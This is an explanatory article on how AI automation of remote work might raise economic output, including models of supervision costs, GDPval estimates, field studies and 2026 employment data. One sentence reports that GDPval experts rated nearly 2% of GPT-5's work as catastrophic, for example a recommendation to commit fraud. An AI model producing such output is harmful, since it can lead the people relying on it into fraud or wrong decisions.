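If AI could do all remote work, companies might soon have all they could use, or they might keep finding profitable ways to use more. History has examples of both. Farming became far more productive, but people wanted only so much food, and agriculture shrank to between 1% and 2% of the US economy. When powered looms made textiles cheap in Britain, the industry grew into a major part of the economy.

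Barnett used a standard formula for combining two kinds of work:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is total output, R is the amount of remote work, and N is the amount of non-remote work. A is technology in general, and α, which Barnett set at 0.34, is the weight on remote work. If Y, R, N and A all start at 1, increasing R shows how the formula behaves.

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). As R grows, 0.34/R shrinks toward zero and output approaches 1/0.66, or about 1.52 times its starting level. Output can exceed that limit only if N also increases. At σ = 10, ρ is 0.9, and output is roughly 0.3 times R once R is large. A hundredfold increase in remote work raises output about 31-fold, and a thousandfold increase raises it about 300-fold.

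Barnett considered 100- to 1,000-fold increases in R, with tens of billions of AI workers running in data centers. Ten billion of them might need the equivalent of 250 million Nvidia H100 chips running at full efficiency, which he thought chipmakers could supply in the early 2030s. He also assumed that about half of the people who lost remote jobs would move to non-remote work. At σ = 0.5, output then roughly doubles, because the extra people raise the limit set by N. At σ = 10, it grows more than tenfold. Spread over a decade, the first increase would mean average growth of more than 7% a year, and the second more than 25%. Barnett considered the second increase more likely.

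If AI only fills existing remote jobs, so that R stays at 1, and half of the displaced workers move to other work, the formula gives a rise in output of about 16% at either elasticity. That is a large gain, but almost all of the growth in Barnett's tenfold scenario comes from using much more remote work than before.

### Where supervision enters the model

Barnett assumed that AI fully automates remote work, so the number of human workers doesn't limit how much can be done. It would if people had to supervise the AI. Suppose a bookkeeper takes 20 hours to close a company's accounts and two hours to check an AI's version. If all bookkeepers switched to checking, they could complete at most ten times as many sets of accounts as before. To complete a hundred times as many, they would have to check each set in 12 minutes.

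The table is an illustration made for this reference, not one of Barnett's results. It uses his formula with α = 0.34 and keeps non-remote work fixed. In the table, supervised AI increases remote work tenfold, and independent AI increases it a hundredfold.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with supervised AI (R × 10) | Output with independent AI (R × 100) | Gain from independence |
|---|---|---|---|
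| 0.5 | 1.44 times | 1.51 times | 5% |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 4.8 times | 2.2-fold |
| 4 | 3.5 times | 26 times | 7-fold |
| 10 | 3.8 times | 31 times | 8-fold |

Removing the supervisors adds little at σ = 0.5, because supervised AI already provides nearly all the remote work the economy can use. At σ = 10, the economy can use almost any amount, so the need for supervision prevents most of the possible gain.

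At low elasticities, holding non-remote work fixed understates the value of independent AI, because it ignores the other work supervisors could do. If independent AI let half of the former remote workers take non-remote jobs, as Barnett assumed, output at σ = 0.5 would reach 1.89 times its starting level, compared with 1.44 times if they all stayed to supervise. Most of that difference comes from the added non-remote work, such as building houses or caring for patients, and very little from the extra AI work.

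Supervision can also fall gradually. If the accountant's check took one hour instead of two, remote work could grow 20-fold, and output at σ = 10 would rise from 3.8 to 6.9 times its starting level. If the check took 24 minutes, output would reach 16 times that level. In this calculation, full independence doesn't cause a jump in value by itself. Value jumps only if supervision time falls suddenly. If AI gets steadily more reliable and companies gradually trust it with more, the economy could grow very fast without a sudden jump.

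The tenfold limit is only an assumption. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday are well below it, though an agent-workday may contain more or less work than a person's. The limit also assumes that people check everything equally closely. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) instead models AI as doing some essential tasks alone while others still require a human. If a company's payments require human approval, AI can do all the other accounting unsupervised, but the number of payments the company makes still depends on how quickly people can approve them.

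### The evidence from the pandemic

Barnett's main evidence for a σ as high as 10 was the COVID-19 pandemic, when about a third of US workers switched to working remotely. US output fell by about 9% between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected, and part of the fall came from people stopping work altogether. Barnett reasoned that output would have fallen much more if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting his formula to US data since 2008 gave σ = 12.9, a figure he said to take "with a huge grain of salt".

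*Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that the jobs that moved online were the ones easiest to do there. An accountant who starts working from her kitchen still does accounting, so her move shows little about whether more accounting can replace bricklaying. The US government also spent heavily to support the economy, which kept output up for reasons unrelated to remote work.

Barnett raised a version of the first problem. People may have worked in offices before the pandemic mainly because it made them slightly more productive, even though their work could be done remotely. In that case, the pandemic is evidence that a large share of work is remote, but not that remote work easily replaces other work. He replied that automation would have a very large economic effect either way. That is true when σ is around 1 or higher, but at σ = 0.5 a larger remote share raises output much less. With α at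 0.46, the share of wages that Dingel and Neiman found, output could then rise at most 1.85-fold if non-remote work stayed fixed.

He also noted that official statistics may miss declines in quality, such as when a doctor talks to a patient by video instead of examining them. The pandemic seems to be weak evidence for a high elasticity, because it changed where people worked, while the model depends on what happens when the amount of remote work increases.

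Barnett also cites evidence on skilled and unskilled workers. A review of 682 estimates found that most put the elasticity of substitution between them at 1 to 3, and that correcting for publication bias would raise it to about 4. At σ = 4, the model still gives a 26-fold increase with independent AI, so a large increase doesn't require σ = 10. But skilled work isn't the same as remote work. Surgeons are highly skilled, but most of their work isn't remote. Employers can also often train unskilled workers to do skilled work, but training can't enable a bookkeeper to lay bricks remotely.

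### Why a high elasticity might not last

*Comment on Barnett (2025)* makes a stronger objection, which would apply even if Barnett measured σ correctly. The elasticity σ describes how easily companies can make small substitutions starting from today's economy, and it may be very different after remote work has grown a hundredfold.

The comment demonstrates this with an economy made of an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, which both use remote and non-remote work but in different proportions. When remote work becomes cheap, accounting does too, and customers buy more of it and less bricklaying. For the economy as a whole, remote work therefore seems to replace non-remote work easily. But the accounting firm needs some non-remote work for every set of accounts, perhaps to visit clients or maintain its offices. Once customers have shifted most of their spending to accounting, they can't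 substitute much further, and the firm's need for non-remote work begins to limit output. In one version, σ starts above 10, but total output never exceeds about 2.3 times its original level.

That result depends on extreme assumptions. The two firms can barely substitute between remote and non-remote work, and about a quarter of the accounting firm's original inputs are non-remote. When the comment raises accounting's remote share to 99% and keeps substitution within the firms just as difficult, output rises about 50-fold. The comment therefore shows that measurements from a normal economy can't rule out output stopping at 2.3 times, though it doesn't show that output would stop there. The important question is then how many products people want that require almost no physical work.

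The comment also argues that σ could be lower than 0.5. Barnett took that value from studies of how consumers choose between food and other goods, and called it pessimistic. Studies of how industries choose between the materials and services they buy from each other often find values much closer to zero. At zero, extra remote work would add nothing unless non-remote work grew with it.

### Weak links and ways around them

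Other economists expect bottlenecks to slow growth for decades. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) modeled production as a chain of essential tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) below 1. In this model, infinite output of some tasks still gives finite total output, which is limited by the "weak links" that people still perform. In their main simulation, faster automation makes output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be if growth stayed constant.

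These numbers don't directly contradict Barnett's. Jones and Tonetti based their simulation on how automation has progressed since 1950, while Barnett asked what would happen if AI took over all remote work. Jones and Tonetti's estimates are also very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT how many tasks had already been automated. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey suggests adding digital workers to their model as a separate kind of labor that companies can increase through investment. This could ease the main limit on growth, the slow growth of human labor, but only for tasks that digital workers can do.

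Forecasts differ widely on how soon automation will raise growth. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that annual growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier.

Physical work may also become less of a limit as people's spending changes. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues that as people get richer, they spend more on goods that are valuable for their weight, such as computer chips and medical devices. Much of the difficulty of making these goods lies in design, research and coordination, which a remote worker can do. A better heart valve design, for example, might be worth more than several thousand extra tons of concrete.

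AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) uses medicine to argue the opposite. AI may make diagnosis very cheap, but hospitals will still need people to insert tubes, move patients and change the beds. The paper also points out that a pound of corn sells for about 10 cents on the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs roughly $4 in a shop. Machines have made growing corn so cheap that nearly all of the price of the chips comes from later steps such as transport, packaging and stocking shelves. Growing corn for free would make the chips only about 3% cheaper. Both arguments are probably right about different products, so the elasticity is likely to be high for medical devices and low for nursing.

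### Remote tasks that AI can't automate

In Barnett's model, AI can do all remote tasks. This assumption is reasonable for estimating what a drop-in worker would be worth, because such a worker could by definition do any remote job. It is optimistic as a forecast, since the best agent matched freelancers on only 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index projects in July 2026.

The gain would be smaller if AI took over most remote tasks but left some for people, such as those that clients or the law reserve for a human. If AI could do three-quarters of the remote tasks in Barnett's model, α would fall to about 0.26. With σ at 0.5 and the remaining work fixed, output could rise by at most about 34%, compared with 52% if AI did all of them. The remaining remote tasks would limit output in the same way as physical tasks.

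### When full independence matters most

Full independence is worth most in fields that can use much more remote work without much more physical work. A company that designs software or searches for new materials by computer might try a hundred times as many ideas if its staff didn't have to check each one. Supervision would be the main limit on the company's output if it had enough computing power. If chips were scarce and it could run only ten times as much AI work as its staff used to do, supervisors who each handled ten AIs wouldn't limit its output.

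An AI's independence is worth much less in a plumbing firm. The AI could answer every call, plan the best routes and keep perfect accounts, but the firm could still fix only as many pipes as its plumbers had time for. Saving the two hours a month that somebody spends checking the accounts would hardly change that, unless the AI freed the bookkeeper to become a plumber.

Research could matter more than its current share of the economy suggests, because it might produce better robots and so remove the physical limit, as Aschenbrenner expected. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, Erdil and Barnett have argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary jobs across the economy. If they are right, a supervised AI researcher like the one OpenAI plans for 2028 would affect the economy less than AI that can do many ordinary jobs, even if those jobs need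 less intelligence.

How long physical work would continue to limit growth is very uncertain. In an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI automates mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. That gap of about 80 years depends on the assumptions that physical work needs vastly more computing power than mental work and that the world's supply of computing power grows by 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year, the same model would give a gap of about 23 years. During the gap, even a business whose AI never needs checking might have to wait for people to do physical work such as roof repairs.

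## Economic effects of AI whose work is checked

AI can save a company money before it can serve as a drop-in worker. Whether checked AI work costs less than giving the whole task to a person depends on how often the AI succeeds and how much the checking costs.

### When checked work pays

Suppose a person charges h to do a task, the AI costs c per attempt, a review costs r, and the AI succeeds with probability p. The company pays for the attempt and the review every time. For a share 1 − p of tasks it also pays the person to do the work from scratch. The average cost per task is

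checked work = c + r + (1 − p)h

This assumes that the review catches every error. If h is $100, c is $2, r is $20 and p is 50%, the average cost is $72, so an AI that fails at half its tasks still saves the company 28%. Checked work is cheaper than human work whenever p is above (c + r)/h, or 22% in this example.

The formula treats failed work as worthless, which can understate the AI's value. In Epoch AI's October test, the best models met 65% of the criteria but produced nothing a manager would have accepted, so p was zero. If a person could fix each piece of work for $40, the total would be $62, still less than $100. But fixing bad work can cost more than starting again, as Ho found with his article.

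Assuming perfect review greatly understates the cost of using the AI. If reviewers catch 80% of failures and each missed failure costs the company $2,100, checked work at a 50% success rate costs $272 per task, nearly three times the cost of a person who makes no mistakes. To bring the cost below $100, reviewers would have to catch more than 97% of failures. A company can therefore afford an unreliable AI only where mistakes are easy to spot or do little damage.

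### When to stop checking

If nobody checks the work, the company saves the review but pays for every failure. Let L be the full cost of an undetected failure, including any later repair. Unattended work then costs c + (1 − p)L, which is less than the cost of checked work when

(1 − p)(L − h) < r

The table applies this rule with the same prices as before. Its last column gives the number of consecutive checked tasks without a failure that the company would need to be 95% confident that the AI meets the requirement.

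| Cost of an undetected failure (L) | Highest failure rate at which skipping review pays | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 20% | 14 |
| $600 | 4% | 74 |
| $2,100 | 1% | 299 |
| $20,100 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The reliability an employer needs depends on the job, not on the definition of AGI. An AI that fails 4% of the time could send payment reminders unattended but still need an accountant to check a tax return it prepared, so no single success rate would make it a drop-in worker for both tasks.

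The evidence in the last column can take a long time to collect. A small company that closes its books once a month would need almost 25 years to see 299 clean closes. A vendor with 300 similar clients could see that many in a month, though it would have to start counting again after any change to the model that might affect its error rate.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar rule from a model in which the reviewer chooses how long to look for errors. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it means losing ten hours later. Checking stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.85%. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows how reliable the AI is responds to a better AI by checking for less time, so the work gets done faster but about 0.85% of it still goes out with an error.

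The savings disappear if the reviewer trusts the AI too much. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but the extra errors make the total cost 33.5 minutes higher. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told that the drafting AI made a tenth as many errors as it really did, and in none when told the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a company that judges its reviewers only by speed would probably reward the careless ones.

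Making work easier to check also lowers the failure rate below which unattended work pays. If a clear list of sources cut the cost of review from $20 to $5, unattended work at L = $2,100 would pay only if its failure rate were below 0.25%. Better review tools could therefore keep people in the process for longer while making it much cheaper.

### What GDPval implies about savings

OpenAI used the same cost formula in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), its test of tasks from 44 occupations. *GDPval* estimated that human experts took an average of 404 minutes, worth $361, to complete a task, based on the 220 tasks analyzed. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86. If nobody checked its work, GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the experts, but graders preferred its work to the experts' only 39% of the time.

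| How the expert uses GPT-5 | Speed compared with working alone | Cost advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the work unchecked, ignoring differences in quality | 90 times as fast | 474 times cheaper |
| Tries it once, checks, and redoes rejected work | 1.12 times as fast | 1.18 times cheaper |
| Keeps trying and checking until the work is acceptable | 1.39 times as fast | 1.63 times cheaper |

GPT-4o, a weaker model, won only 12.5% of comparisons, and trying it once made the expert slower than working alone. A model's success rate had to exceed roughly 28% to save time and 24% to save money, because each review cost about a quarter of what the task was worth.

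These 2025 estimates are out of date, since GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons by February 2026. With that rate and the other costs unchanged, the formula gives a cost about half that of an expert working alone. Even a perfect model would make the work only about four times cheaper if checking each result still cost $86 of an expert's time. Lijo puts the limit on the speedup from GPT-5 at 3.6 times.

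Patwardhan and colleagues probably underestimated the savings in one way, because they counted GPT-5's work as a failure whenever the human's was better. Other experts who rated the losing work most often called it acceptable but weaker, and put only about 29% of it in the two categories for unusable work. If the expert redid only that 29%, GPT-5 would have made the tasks about 2.4 times cheaper. The paper also left out the cost of reviewing the human's work, though many companies would review it anyway.

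The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic failures, which matters most when no one checks the work. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or nearly 2% of all its work, as catastrophic (for example, a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud). Even if every other failure were harmless, an $86 review would be worth paying for whenever a catastrophic failure cost more than about $5,000.

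### Field studies of checked work

GDPval's savings are calculations. Studies of people at work show more directly what happens when AI produces drafts faster than people can check them.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by how many pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer got accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that the company almost reached the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience. Extra days worked explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the new changes were larger than before.

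Each reviewer soon had about twice as many changes to handle. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved code without leaving a comment. But the company didn't have to undo or fix changes more often than before. This could mean the missing human review had been adding little, as Lijo's model would predict once AI gets better. It could also mean the damage takes longer to appear, for instance if nobody understands the code well enough to change it a year later.

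He and colleagues couldn't assign AI to developers at random, so they compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They consider this strong evidence that AI raised output, but are less sure by how much. The company was an unusually good place for AI, with no limit on how much its engineers could use, and even there AI barely raised output in old code.

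Randomized evidence on programming is becoming hard to collect. METR (2026) had found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025, and began a larger experiment that August to see whether newer tools had changed this. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes AI look less useful than it is, and METR considers the results unreliable. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers had misjudged their speed before, gave the lowest estimates.

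*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of supervised AI at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. In August 2024, 302 customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, while 345 others worked without it. The supervising workers could take over a chat at any time, and software flagged chats that seemed to be going badly.

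The agent resolved 35% of its chats without a person taking over, and these were 65% shorter than similar chats handled by people. When a person had to take over because a request was beyond the agent, the chat took 19% longer than if a person had handled it from the start. If the software stepped in only after the customer was frustrated, the chat took 41% longer. Overall, chats suitable for the agent became about 17% shorter, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The agent was suited to only about 6% of all chats, so the company's average chat became 3% shorter.

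That trial used a 2024 model, and a current one would presumably resolve more chats. But it still illustrates how a failed attempt can make the remaining work harder, which the formula leaves out. The person taking over has to deal with an annoyed customer as well as the original problem. Workers also put less effort into those chats.

A review cited in *Queue & AI* (2026) found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in randomized trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. *Queue & AI* argues that a lower average time can hide a new problem, because errors that escape review come back later as extra work. A few such jobs can delay all the work behind them. For example, an accountant who gets three sets of books back in the week before a tax deadline may have to delay other clients' work.

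### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, is one of the best-known businesses to have replaced customer-service workers with AI. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot it had built with OpenAI and launched earlier that year was doing the work of 700 agents, Fortune (2024) reported. By November 2025 the figure had risen to 853, and chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski put the savings at $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

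A customer-service chatbot usually does unattended work, since nobody reads each reply before the customer does. The formula supports this because most mistakes do little harm. A customer who gets a useless answer about a late parcel can ask again or ask for a person. In effect, the customer checks the work without the company paying for it.

Klarna kept some people in customer service. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes AI answering the easy questions while people provide a premium service, with some agents logging in when demand is high. Critics also said the company had "overpivoted" to AI. A chatbot can do as much work as 853 people without fully replacing any one of their jobs, because the difficult chats still need a person.

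Klarna reports that its headcount fell 49% between late 2022 and late 2025 while its revenue rose 104%. Much of that fall can't be due to its customer-service chatbot, although the staff numbers are often quoted as evidence of what AI can do. Klarna outsourced customer-service work, so many of the agents whose work the chatbot took over would have been on another company's payroll. The decline also began more than a year before the chatbot launched. According to Fortune (2026), Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has relied on about 20% of staff leaving each year, and says the company can do without replacing them because AI is progressing so quickly.

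The evidence on service costs also does not isolate the effect of AI. Klarna said, according to Finextra, that its customer-service costs per transaction fell 40% between early 2023 and early 2025, with satisfaction unchanged. Its chatbot existed for only about half of that period, and some costs per transaction can fall without AI when a company's sales grow quickly.

Klarna's revenue rose 12% and its net loss shrank in the third quarter of 2026, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026), which credits higher payment volumes and slower growth in transaction costs. More than two and a half years after the launch, Klarna is good evidence that a company can automate a large amount of simple customer service and keep growing, but weak evidence about how much AI has added to profits.

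### Jobs, productivity and revenue in 2026

If checked AI work were already changing the economy, the effect might appear in employment before total output. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks payroll records from 25,000 US companies. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

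The lab also used Anthropic's data on how people use its models. It distinguished automating use, where people hand over a whole task, from assisting use, where they work on it with the AI. Young workers' employment was weaker in occupations with a high share of automating use, but had no clear relationship with assisting use. This suggests that AI affects jobs most where people delegate to it, but doesn't prove that unattended work is responsible, because someone who delegates a report may still check every page before sending it.

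It also doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. Tasks that are easy to hand to AI may also be easy to send abroad, or to postpone when money is tight. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists studies that disagree. One in Denmark found the same pattern by age, but no difference between firms that encouraged AI use and those that didn't. Another attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work. But earlier work by members of the Stanford group found that the pattern remained after controlling for remote work and interest rates. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample, so even a large effect on them would barely change total employment.

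A wider measure shows a similar slowdown. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that the US has 1.5 million, or about 4.5%, fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown found that companies had mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off. They named AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic. The other causes are more likely to explain the first part of the decline, because the AI models of early 2023 could do very little office work from start to finish.

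Customer service is a more specific test because chatbots compete directly with its workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment fell substantially among young customer-service workers but grew among young home health aides, whose work is less exposed to AI. Across exposed occupations, the decline fades among older workers, so companies still seem to want experienced people in these jobs.

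Productivity figures show even less sign of an effect. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also found no break in the growth of total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. The lab found strong evidence for two of its 12 signs of an AI-driven transformation. One was the share of income going to capital, but that share had been rising since long before ChatGPT.

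Useful gains could easily go unnoticed in these figures. Suppose AI lets workers do the tasks that fill a tenth of all working hours 1.4 times as fast, about the speedup GDPval estimated for GPT-5 with repeated tries. Output per hour would rise by about 3%. Spread over three years, that would add about one percentage point to annual growth, which other changes in the economy could offset.

AI revenue is growing much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached about $131 billion a year by October 2026. Customers clearly expect to benefit from AI even though many of them still check its work, but their spending doesn't show how much more they produce.

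### The case for large effects before a drop-in worker

Technology has transformed jobs that no machine at the time could do completely, including the job of accounting clerk. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* describes how computers took over these clerks' filing and simple arithmetic. Over about 40 years their employment fell 32% and their wages rose 39%, because the remaining work was harder and fewer people could do it. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the more skilled part of the job, and employment grew 175% while wages fell 13%.

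If a bookkeeper who checks an AI's work can handle the accounts of three companies instead of one, two other bookkeepers may lose their jobs even though the AI can't do any of the three jobs alone. They might keep their jobs if cheaper bookkeeping led many more companies to buy it. In either case the effects would be large, and a definition of AGI based on whether an AI can replace a whole employee would not capture them.

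The cost formula strengthens this argument. If AI succeeds 99% of the time, a task that costs $100 by hand costs $23 with full review. With a perfect AI and no review, it would cost $2. Most of the saving on existing work is therefore available while people still check everything. If about a third of the economy's work is remote, as Barnett estimated, doing it for $23 instead of $100 would free roughly a quarter of the economy's resources. This assumes that AI can attempt all remote work and that review is always this cheap, neither of which is true yet.

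### The case for waiting for unattended work

The opposing argument is that companies could do work they can't afford today. Cutting the price of a task from $23 to $2 saves only $21, but it makes the task more than ten times cheaper, so a company could do far more of it. Supervision would also no longer limit output, as it does in the adapted version of Barnett's model. The engineers at He and colleagues' software company had begun to reach that limit because code changes arrived faster than people could review them.

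Gains may also come suddenly once companies can check the AI's work less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. Checking a finished report may take no longer if the AI also found the data and ran the analysis than if it only wrote the text. A company can therefore let the AI do several steps in a row unattended and have a person check only the last one.

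The table illustrates the idea with a five-step job, using the same costs as before. A person would charge $500. One review at the end costs $20, the same as reviewing a single step, but if any step has gone wrong, the person must redo all five.

| AI success rate on each step | Cost with a review after every step | Cost with one review at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $160 | $235 |
| 95% | $135 | $143 |
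| 97% | $125 | $101 |
| 99% | $115 | $55 |

The company should check every step if the AI's success rate is below about 95.5%, and improvements in the AI save it little in that range. Above that rate, it should check only at the end, and costs start to fall quickly as the AI improves. Demirer and colleagues found some evidence that companies already use AI this way, since the steps AI performs tend to be next to each other in a workflow. Part of that evidence depends on a language model's guesses about the order of steps in each occupation.

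The economist Philip Trammell reaches a similar conclusion about sequences of tasks. As Windfall Trust summarizes his argument, automation has a significant effect only after AI can do most of the sequence, so its effects start later but then grow faster than standard models predict. This could explain why productivity has barely changed even though AI can do many separate tasks well.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about the cost of existing work and the other is about how much new work becomes affordable. AI whose work is checked can reduce employment in an occupation, change its wages and save companies a lot of money. Making the economy grow several times faster would probably require much more unsupervised AI work. Even then, not every AI would have to meet the drop-in definition, since companies can stop checking cheap, easily reversed tasks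 years before they let an AI run the payroll alone.

### Slow adoption of capable AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect large economic effects to take decades even if AI becomes very capable. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. In their view, adoption can go only as fast as people change their habits, companies reorganize and institutions write new rules. For example, factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned the whole building around electric power.

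They also expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. One reason, based on the calculations above, is that when an undetected failure costs $20,100, a company needs about 3,000 clean checks before it can justify a decision to stop checking, and it can't speed that up simply by buying a more intelligent model. On this view, a drop-in bookkeeper could exist for years while most companies still had people check its work.

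The speed of adoption so far counts against the slowest version of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. A software company that wanted to double its engineers' output nearly did so in ten months, and AI sales have grown several times faster than a decades-long process would seem to require. But buying AI is much easier than reorganizing around it. The company's engineers gained little when working on code that was many years old, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why established organizations change slowly.

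Their argument is weaker for new companies, which have no old routines to change. He and colleagues found larger gains in code projects started since 2022. A business founded in 2026 can organize its records for an AI bookkeeper from the start and decide in advance which entries a person must see. If that makes it much cheaper to run, its older competitors may have to reorganize sooner than they would like.
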